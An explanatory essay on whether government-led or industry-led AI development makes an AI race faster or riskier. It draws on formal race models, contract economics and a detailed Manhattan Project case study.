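# Government-led and industry-led AI development: how each shapes the race

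## Who runs AI development, and why it could matter for the race

Government-led and industry-led development are two ways of organising work on a powerful new technology. In a government-led programme, the state sets the goal, pays for most of the work and decides whether to continue. In industry-led development, private firms choose the goal, raise the money and decide when to release what they have made. Much work falls between the two, in state-guided industry, where firms compete and the state shapes their direction through funds, purchases, permits or political pressure. Private companies lead advanced AI development today, although governments are becoming more involved. Who runs the work may affect how much developers rush, what they gain by being careful, and how fast the technology advances.

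### Frontier AI, training compute and AGI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained computer program at the core of an AI system. A general-purpose model can write, code and analyse data, while a narrow one might only play chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, uses the term in roughly this sense.

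Under such a definition, the boundary moves every few months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accepts this and defines frontier AI by capability, without a numerical threshold. Some governments prefer a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). A regulator can check a count more easily than a phrase like "most capable", but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the frontier advances. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists both approaches and finds no agreed definition. It also records the complaint that "frontier AI" is hype that draws attention away from present harms and towards hypothetical disasters.

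Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, which matters because people argue about who will "reach AGI first" without agreeing on what would count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard based on the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. A score of 100% would be AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so these scores don't describe current AI. The definition deliberately excludes economic value, so a system could in principle score 100% without being able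 to do most jobs, or transform a good part of the economy while scoring less. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

### Races, and what hurry costs

In a development race, finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, so each side gains by hurrying. Each side chooses how fast to go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper, models this choice for two firms as a number from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability at any date is the sum of its past speeds. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next, in time or capability, and the paper measures it as the difference between the two firms' capabilities.

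Grocery delivery in India is an everyday example. Several apps there competed on a promise to deliver within ten minutes, in a business worth about $11.5 billion. In January 2026 the labour ministry told three of them, Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy, to stop promoting it, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *India orders quick commerce platforms to stop '10-minute' delivery services* (2026). The sector had faced concerns about rash driving. Blinkit changed its slogan first, while Zepto and Swiggy were still advertising ten minutes on Apple's app store on 13 January. The Week's *Curtains on 10-min delivery Zepto Swiggy Flipkart follow Blinkit to drop branding* (2026) reported that by the next day both had dropped the promise, as had Flipkart, another rival. The Independent noted that the government had announced no penalties. Plausibly, no firm wanted to be the only slow one, and a request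 to all of them at once removed that problem.

The better evidence on whether the hurry reduced safety comes from China. Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, reviewed 47 sources and linked risky riding to delivery deadlines, late penalties and pay per order. One of those sources, a survey in Hangzhou, found that riders took risks even when they rated the chance of a crash as high, mainly because of income pressure and strict time limits. In the online posts and comments studied in *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, many riders wrote that they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time. Most of the studies collected data at only one point in time, so they show that tight deadlines and dangerous riding occur together but cannot prove that the deadlines cause the dangerous riding.

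Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date at the expense of testing or caution, whether or not a rival exists. A delivery rider who jumps a red light, for example, is trying to meet a deadline, not beat another rider, even though the delivery companies compete with each other. The difference between schedule pressure and competition matters particularly for government programmes, because a state with no competitor can still set a date and insist on it.

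In AI, the corresponding worry is a "race to the bottom", in which competitors keep cutting safety precautions to gain an advantage. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, gives two ways racing could reduce safety. Developers may invest less in safety throughout, and they may find it harder to slow down or pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the note argues extra time is worth most. Competition can also encourage safety. Rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last incentive may be weak, because customers can spot a late grocery order far more easily than an undertested model.

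### What a government can do short of running everything

The state's possible roles range roughly from weak control to strong. The weakest is funding research through grants, which leave most of the decisions to the researchers. The state can also contract to buy a product or service, while the firm remains free to sell to others. Or it can become a part-owner of a firm, as the US government did when it took a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

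Compulsory orders are different because the firm cannot refuse. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to accept and prioritise government contracts for national defence. The Biden administration extended its use in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about their large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes.

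The next step beyond orders is the contractor-run state monopoly, in which the state reserves an activity for itself and hires a company to carry it out. Nuclear weapons are an American example. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that no private actor may develop them on its own account. Yet a wholly owned subsidiary of Honeywell, the industrial group, runs Sandia National Laboratories, which serves the weapons programme, under contract to the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, according to the acknowledgements of *AI Sovereignty* (2026), whose author works at Sandia. In a state laboratory proper, at the far end of the range, the government owns the site and employs the scientists directly.

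"Roughly" is needed because ownership, funding and control can come apart. At Sandia a private employer does the work while the state pays and sets the mission. With a research grant the state pays and controls rather little. A shareholding may bring no say over any particular product, whereas a customer who accounts for most of a firm's income can have a great deal of say without owning one share. The word "nationalization" hides most of this, and The Cairo Review proposes to ask about four narrower powers:

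- custody, meaning who physically holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work, and that a thief could copy);
- the authority to release a model or hold it back;
- control over who gets access;
- the last word when the developer and the state disagree.

A government can acquire these one at a time. People call it soft nationalization when state control grows through many partial means without a change of ownership. According to the Review's article, Beijing can make a private lab serve as a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door".

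*The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further and claims that every technology with both civilian and military uses that has materially altered state power has ended up under government authority in its national-security applications. Even if that is right, a state could have authority over military uses while playing almost any role in AI development, from a purchase contract upwards, and these roles give it very different powers over how fast anyone develops the next model.

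### Who pays when the work is late

When a government buys development work, the type of contract determines who loses money on a delay. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum, so the supplier pays for any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. In the commonly discussed fixed-fee version, that fee stays the same whatever the work costs.

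Take an invented job that both sides expect to cost $100 million, with $8 million on top for the supplier. It runs a year late and costs $130 million. On cost-plus terms the government, if it agrees to carry on, pays $138 million and the supplier still earns its $8 million. On fixed-price terms the government pays $108 million and the supplier loses $22 million. (Under either contract the government also waits an extra year for the product, and no accounting rule gives that year back.)

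So a supplier on cost-plus terms has little to fear from being late. *Subpart 16.3* (2026), an earlier wording of the US federal purchasing rules, stated that the fixed-fee version provides "only a minimum incentive to control costs". It also explained that such contracts are used because some work is too risky for a company to take on at its own expense. Officials may use them only where they cannot define the requirements well enough, or estimate the costs accurately enough, for a fixed price, as is the case for a lot of frontier research.

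*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten version of the rules, makes fixed-price contracts the default. An executive order of April 2026 also requires agency heads to approve large contracts of other types in writing. The threshold is $100 million at the Department of Defense and $35 million at NASA. Research and development contracts are exempt, so an agency could still pay a company on cost-plus terms to develop a new kind of model. It could not buy a commercial AI service that way, because the rules bar agencies from repaying a company's costs for commercial products and services.

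How fast and how carefully a supplier works depends on more than whether its contract is fixed-price or cost-plus. A cost-plus contract has a ceiling, and a supplier that exceeds it without an official's approval does so at its own risk, so a big overrun gives the government a natural point to stop. A fixed price gives the supplier a motive to finish quickly and to skip any test the contract doesn't require. The rules also allow delivery incentives, which raise the supplier's profit for beating a target date and cut it for missing one. These incentives create schedule pressure even without a rival.

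### Two races at once

Two AI races run at the same time. Firms inside a country race each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States, and states race each other, above all the United States and China. The two races are easy to confuse because the same companies take part in both.

A government has powers over the race among its own firms that nobody has over the race among states. It can regulate the firms, merge them, or let them coordinate. Even letting them coordinate takes some effort, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter AI companies from working together on safety. But a government can change its own competition law. The US government cannot pass a law that slows down a laboratory in Hangzhou, so it has to bargain with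 the Chinese government or try to obstruct it.

This is why a merger of firms directly affects only the first race. Suppose the United States set up a national project, a single government-led effort that pools the country's leading AI companies, staff and computing power. The number of leading American developers would fall to one. Teams inside the project might still race each other, as Forethought notes, but the commercial reason to beat other American companies would be gone. The project would not change the number of Chinese developers.

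A single American project could affect the second race, between the United States and China, only through the size of the American lead and China's reaction. Pooled computing power might speed up American development and widen the lead, and a larger lead would make it easier to slow down later. But the lead would shrink if China pooled its own companies in response while bureaucracy slowed the American project. Leaders who had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it awkward to pause it, however far ahead they were. The Cairo Review raises a related danger, that each government may read the other's controls over its AI companies as preparation for military use. Forethought concludes that it cannot tell whether one project would mean more or less racing between the two countries. That seems right, since the answer depends on how strongly China would respond, which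 nobody has measured.

### Four questions for every case

A wartime bomb programme and a chatbot company have little in common, so comparing them requires questions simple enough to apply to both. The first is how many rivals each had. The count has to separate domestic rivals from foreign ones, and real rivals from imagined ones, because people who believe they have a competitor hurry just as much when it does not exist. The second is who paid for the work, and under what contract. The third is who could stop the work and whether anyone ever did, since a legal power to stop it may mean little if using it would end a career or lose an election.

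The last question, what happened to speed and safety, is the hardest to answer. Judging a programme's speed requires an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. Safety means different things for a rocket, a vaccine and an AI model, and an absence of accidents may reflect care or luck. Several conditions also vary at once. If a programme was state-led, had an enormous budget and took place during a war, we cannot tell from its speed alone which of these made it fast.

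## What formal models say about the number of competitors

Researchers can use a formal model to vary the number of competitors while holding everything else fixed, which they cannot do with historical cases. But the results depend on the model's assumptions about how developers behave. Safety and speed need separate models, because an extra competitor can make a technology arrive earlier and also make it more dangerous.

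### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model that later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

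A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 2, the gap in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If μ is close to zero, winning depends almost entirely on who takes fewer precautions, and the teams take none.

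The answer is easiest to follow when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But with n equal teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now carries extra risk, which costs it ε/n. The team stops trimming when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

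s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

The formula also shows why the number of teams matters. A team in a field of five wins only one time in five, so it seldom bears the consequences of its own recklessness, but its incentive to cut corners is as strong as in a field of two.

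Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

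(None of these is a forecast. They depend on an arbitrary scale for capability, and only the comparisons between them mean anything.)

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, and halving enmity lowers the risk wherever it was above zero. When all teams know each other's capability and enmity is e = 1, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead over the runner-up. That lead averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions when there are more teams.

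More teams make the race riskier, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks and strong ones are careful, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. At an enmity of e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The benefit is limited, because at that level of enmity going from two teams to five helps only once the risk is already down to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging groups to merge, and think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

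### When it helps to know where the rival stands

The third, unexpected result is that information tends to raise the danger. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At full enmity, teams that know only their own capability are safer than teams that know everyone's, provided capability matters enough, but this does not always hold at lower enmity. For example, at e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% for two teams that each know only their own capability and 42% for two that know both.

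This result depends heavily on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. In their model, a better score only improves the odds of winning, and a parameter they call decisiveness determines how much. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 88% when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

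Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When two states can see each other's capabilities, both may race less hard if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are nearly level. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. They expect early research, where luck plays a large part, to be less decisive than the final stages. If so, disclosing capabilities would help early in a race and could do harm near its end.

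Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and could not check, so it hurried. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model so far, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, after it knew how large its lead was, when the model predicts it would relax. Producing more of an existing missile is also closer to an ordinary arms build-up than to the race for a new technology that the model describes.

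Another extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues probably matters more for AI. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but in practice developers that are behind also test and release systems. When the loser's precautions count as well, each state invests less in safety because it bears less of the consequence of its own choice. At full enmity, with neither state knowing its capability, giving equal weight to the winner's and loser's precautions halves the safety of both.

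### Two governments deciding how fast to go

A government that controls the pace of its own companies might still face a rival government. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race between governments for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. They call the model mathematically neutral because its assumptions favour neither hurrying nor restraint. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily.

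In one model, two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the cautious country develops it with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

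Suppose, purely for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter. The expected payoffs to one country are then:

| This country / the other country | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline / baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated / baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline / accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated / accelerated | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each when mutual caution would have given them 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, each country does best to copy the other, which makes it a coordination game. Mutual caution is now stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and each country needs some assurance about what the other will do. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when the cost rises above (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 in this example.

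Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on what the two governments believe about c, the shared cost. The dilemma arises only if they believe c is smaller than half the gap between first and second place. A government that expected acceleration to end in catastrophe wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma, although it might still hurry if it thought the other side was hurrying.

That last part depends heavily on the assumption that a single accelerating country creates all the danger, so a second adds none by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things they would change. If two accelerating countries were much more dangerous than one, a country could have good reason to hold back even while its rival accelerated.

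In a longer version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI progress until then. Caution is then easier to sustain when AGI seems far off. With c at 10 and a 5% chance of AGI in each round, mutual caution holds if each country earns about half a point more per round from it than from breaking away. At a 50% chance, each has to earn ten points more. A cautious country may well earn less, if the faster developer sells more before AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation can also keep both countries cautious if both do better before AGI under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration, and if each can detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore put much of their emphasis on verification.

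This model represents only countries, and assumes that they guide what their firms do and can always shift resources from reducing risk to making progress. That describes a government-led programme fairly well but an industry-led one rather badly, since the United States would have to slow several competing firms before it could offer China a slower pace. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information, payoffs and view of the danger.

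### Five teams or one: which is faster?

None of these models can show whether competition brings AGI sooner. Armstrong and colleagues model who wins the race, but not when. Even in RAND's longer version, the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is the same whether or not the countries accelerate, so accelerating affects which country gets there first but not when AGI arrives.

Models of patent races, in which firms spend money to be first to an invention, are more useful for questions about timing. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes that each firm's completion date is uncertain and that spending more raises its rate of success. If the firms' completion dates are independent, the rate at which any of them succeeds first is the sum of their individual rates.

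In an illustration with invented numbers, five independent teams each have a success rate r of 0.1 a year, so any one of them alone would take ten years on average. Together they reach a first success at a rate of 5r, or after two years on average. If their staff and money were instead pooled in one team, and its success rate grew as resources to the power 0.7 (so that doubling the resources raised the rate by about 62%), its rate would be 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times r. The pooled team would take about 3.2 years on average, longer than the five separate teams, while spending just as much.

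The exponent settles this result. At exactly 1, pooling makes no difference. At 1.2, the pooled team reaches about 6.9r and wins comfortably. An exponent below 1 is plausible for adding people to a project that already has plenty, since they get in each other's way or work on less promising tasks. It is much less plausible if success requires one very large purchase. Say the decisive step is a training run that costs three times any single team's budget. Then none of the five can take it, their combined rate is zero until somebody raises more money, and the pooled team's 3.1r looks very good. (Loury allows for a milder case of this, in which returns to spending increase at first and diminish later.)

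Duplication also reverses the answer. The sum of 5r assumes that the teams' successes are independent. If all five follow the same method and would succeed or fail together, their combined rate is just r. If they overlap only partly and are worth three independent attempts, their combined rate is 3r, slightly below the pooled team's. AI companies that read the same papers and hire each other's staff may be worth fewer independent attempts than there are companies, though nobody seems to have measured how many fewer.

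The illustration also holds total spending fixed, but rivalry changes it. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it faces more rivals, yet the first success still comes sooner because the additional firms more than make up for the reduction. Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck find a similar pattern in a model of firms whose products differ in quality. After a new firm enters, each existing firm innovates less, but total innovation rises in most market structures.

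Competition speeds up the work, but it also leads to too much spending. Each firm in Loury's model ignores how its own spending lowers the others' chance of winning, so firms spend more than would be best for society, and too many of them join. The model counts only money, and adding a risk of disaster would strengthen the case against the extra entrants.

*Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) recounts a long disagreement among economists about whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a firm which already has a monopoly may innovate too little, because a new product would reduce the profits from its old one. More recent research finds that the effect of competition depends on circumstances. Arrow's argument applies to a private monopoly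 created by merger, but less clearly to a state project, which may have a budget to protect but has no product sales.

### Running several attempts under one roof

A pooled project can fund several attempts at once and drop the weaker ones, as the US Air Force sometimes did when buying aircraft. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, also written for RAND, Nelson (1959) found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

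Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. A fighter prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built side by side, it falls to $88 million and about 51 months, because the Air Force is less likely to have to finish a poor design. Three prototypes cost slightly more than one but save over eleven months.

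Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying prototypes one after another. Building up to three in sequence, and stopping at the first good one, costs only about $80 million but takes almost 66 months. So a buyer can generally spend more to finish sooner, and the more valuable the result, the more attempts are worth running at once. For AI, this reasoning favours having many small teams explore methods cheaply, followed by a joint effort on the largest training run, provided small experiments predict what will work at scale.

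A single organisation could in principle do all of this internally, but keeping its teams independent is difficult. Scherer notes that if an organisation favours certain broad technical approaches, its attempts will tend to explore the same possibilities and miss the same ones. Five separately owned companies at least have five managements, and one may fund an idea the others think is foolish.

### What merging a country's developers would change

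A merger would move number, enmity and information together. Take five teams, four American and one Chinese, which know nothing about each other's capability, with enmity at 0.3 and μ at 1. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 33% risk of disaster. If the American teams merge and nothing else changes, two teams remain and the risk falls to zero. But if China reads the merger as a hostile act and enmity rises to 0.8, the risk comes to about 38%, slightly worse than before. (With enmity above 0.4 at the start, the smaller number wins whatever China does, because the model stops at an enmity of 1.)

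Enmity between governments could plausibly rise because states may fear for their security if a competitor wins, whereas firms lose money. A race between governments might also raise tension itself. *AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it could make conflict between great powers more likely. Forethought's argument about having one project or several depends on similar considerations. But according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races to deploy risky technologies, a state that is behind and is either not very capable or only moderately adversarial waits until it has caught up before using such a technology.

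Government leadership could increase or reduce what competitors know about each other. Merged teams would know everything about each other, but this does no harm because they would no longer be rivals. A secret government programme would reveal less to foreign governments than companies that publish test results and sell their models to anyone. A foreign government might then overestimate the programme, as the US Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles. An openly announced project with inspections would reveal more, which is reassuring if the lead is large but dangerous if the race is close and decisive.

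The equations leave out some of what would matter most about a merger. Armstrong and colleagues draw a merged team's capability from the same range as before, so pooling talent or computing power cannot widen its lead, and bureaucracy cannot shrink it. In their model, which omits schedule pressure from a president who has promised a date, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners. The equations also leave out the possibility that someone calls a halt halfway through, that companies find faults in each other's systems, or that customers pay extra for a safer one. Hurrying cannot backfire either, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that minor accidents could provoke a public backlash and make the faster country lose its advantage.

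## The atomic bomb: a state monopoly in wartime

The US government supervised about three years of slow uranium research before the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People often cite the project as proof that a state can develop a technology very quickly. The earlier research came under government supervision after Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might be working on a bomb, and Roosevelt set up a committee. The first federal payment was $6,000, in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy.

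In 1941 a British group, the MAUD committee, concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years. The head of the American committee filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, and a physicist had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The American programme spent $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. State control alone didn't make the work fast, and Roosevelt's decision to treat the bomb as urgent, almost whatever it cost, did much more to speed it up.

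### How the Army bought speed

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes huge plants. A nuclear reactor can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists can separate much more easily. In the summer of 1942 nobody had a useful quantity of either material, or a working reactor.

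That September the Army gave the whole job to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within two days he had obtained a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had put off buying, and a higher priority for scarce materials. He could draw on powers that no company has. The government took the land for its three main sites under a wartime act, and some residents had only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. When the Army could not get enough copper for one plant's magnets, it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. Gosling thinks secrecy helped too, because Groves could largely ignore peacetime politics as long as the White House backed him.

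Private companies built and ran the plants. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor. DuPont had warned that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. It took the job for its costs plus one dollar, because it was still sensitive about accusations of profiteering in the First World War, and it promised to leave the bomb business afterwards. This contract gave DuPont no financial reason to hurry.

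The pressure to hurry came from the war and from Groves. In January 1943 he told the contractors for another plant that its first unit, with 96 vacuum tanks, had to be running by 1 July, even though engineers were still changing the design of the tanks.

Estimates of the project's total cost vary depending on what they include. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945, while Gosling gives about $2.2 billion. Ord puts it at $1.83 billion up to August 1945, equal to nine days of American war spending. In 1944, the peak year, spending on the project was about 0.4% of GDP. About two thirds of the money went on construction. The workforce peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, but conditions were bad and turnover was high, so around half a million people worked on the project at some point.

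In November 1941 a committee of scientists estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million, but the uranium plants ended up costing at least $870 million. A company that had misjudged its costs so badly would normally have to ask its investors for more money, and they could refuse, whereas Groves only had to keep the president's support.

### Several routes at once

In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four methods of producing bomb material and couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. The project dropped the centrifuge that November and added thermal diffusion in 1944. The cost shares below come from Ord. Much of the rest of the budget went to the town and services in Tennessee, research, and bombers.

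| Method | How it works | Share of cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter uranium passes more readily through a porous barrier | 26% | Still had no reliable barrier in spring 1944; later supplied partly enriched uranium |
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend the path of lighter uranium more | 24% | Started four months late; worked well at high purity |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter uranium collects near the hot wall of a pipe | 1% | Added late, for the first stage of enrichment |
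| Plutonium production | Reactors make plutonium and chemists extract it | 20% | Supplied the Nagasaki bomb |

Nelson later argued for parallel projects on the assumption that prototypes would be cheap. Groves took a much more expensive approach, skipping the pilot plants for separating uranium and building full-size plants for several methods. At the electromagnetic plant, tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out because of rust and sediment in the cooling oil, until Groves shut the first unit down in December 1943. A pilot plant would probably have revealed some of these faults, but building one would have taken time, so it is hard to say how much time Groves saved by skipping it.

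The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, so in hindsight the project could have saved most of its money by making only plutonium. But a plutonium bomb had to be set off by implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides at once, and nobody knew whether that would work. Ord suggests that if the scientists had understood this difficulty at the start, they might well have abandoned plutonium. The uranium plants gave the project another way to build a bomb if plutonium failed. They also duplicated each other less than they seemed to, because each worked best at a different level of purity and the engineers eventually ran them in series.

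A single management still missed useful methods. After the war, small American and Soviet teams got centrifuges working that were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. British and Soviet scientists had also given up on centrifuges, so more independent projects wouldn't necessarily have helped. Thermal diffusion came from the US Navy, which Roosevelt had kept out of the project. Groves had not kept up with the Navy's research and only learned how useful it was in April 1944, when Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote to him. Groves then ordered a plant with more than twenty times as many columns as the Navy's, to be ready in ninety days.

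### A rival that had already stopped

Within the United States, having one project limited the racing. Laboratories working on different separation methods competed hard in the autumn of 1942 because they knew that meetings in November would decide which methods survived, and the centrifuge team lost. Britain also joined the American project instead of building its own wartime bomb, which removed a possible competitor. The merger made the work faster too, and Ord thinks the Americans would very probably not have finished during the war without British help.

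Neither Groves nor Roosevelt could end the race with Germany in this way. German chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1938, and many of the physicists who had fled Europe believed Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. American fears peaked in mid-1942, at almost the same time as the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort to justify a crash programme during the war. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the Manhattan Project a sprint based on a mistake.

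The Americans made the mistake partly because they did surprisingly little spying on the German programme. In 1943, some of their leading scientists were so worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material that they began working out how to make such a weapon themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it. A lack of information about a rival made this race more dangerous, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having more information tends to do so.

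By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while other possibilities remained. Better evidence came from Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe to seize documents and laboratories. At Strasbourg in November 1944 it found what its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that this was eight months before the first American test.

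The work went on at full speed. Groves apparently wasn't entirely convinced until spring 1945, but by then there were other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials hoped the bomb would make an invasion unnecessary. Some also wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union joined it. The money already spent was another reason. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

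Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British, left the project before Christmas 1944, according to the introduction to the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay, quotes him as saying that he had stayed on unhappily because the Germans might still find a shortcut, and that he resigned as soon as he learned they had given up. The American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to a summary of an interview with him at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive. He seems to have been the only scientist who left because the Germans had given up. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition against using the bomb without giving Japan a properly informed chance to surrender. It never reached President Truman, and Groves dismissed many of the signers.

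Ord seems right to defend the original decision to race, since a German bomb was a real possibility given what anyone knew in 1942. The claim that a single project relaxes once its rival disappears is harder to defend. The Manhattan Project still had a deadline, the end of the war, which did not depend on Germany having a bomb. The very few people who could have removed this schedule pressure did not want to.

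### Whether a test could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. It might conceivably set off nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, and the reaction might spread around the world. Some colleagues didn't take him seriously, but Oppenheimer did, and he told Arthur Compton, who ran the research in Chicago. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it. The group immediately did more calculations and concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had seemed possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions.

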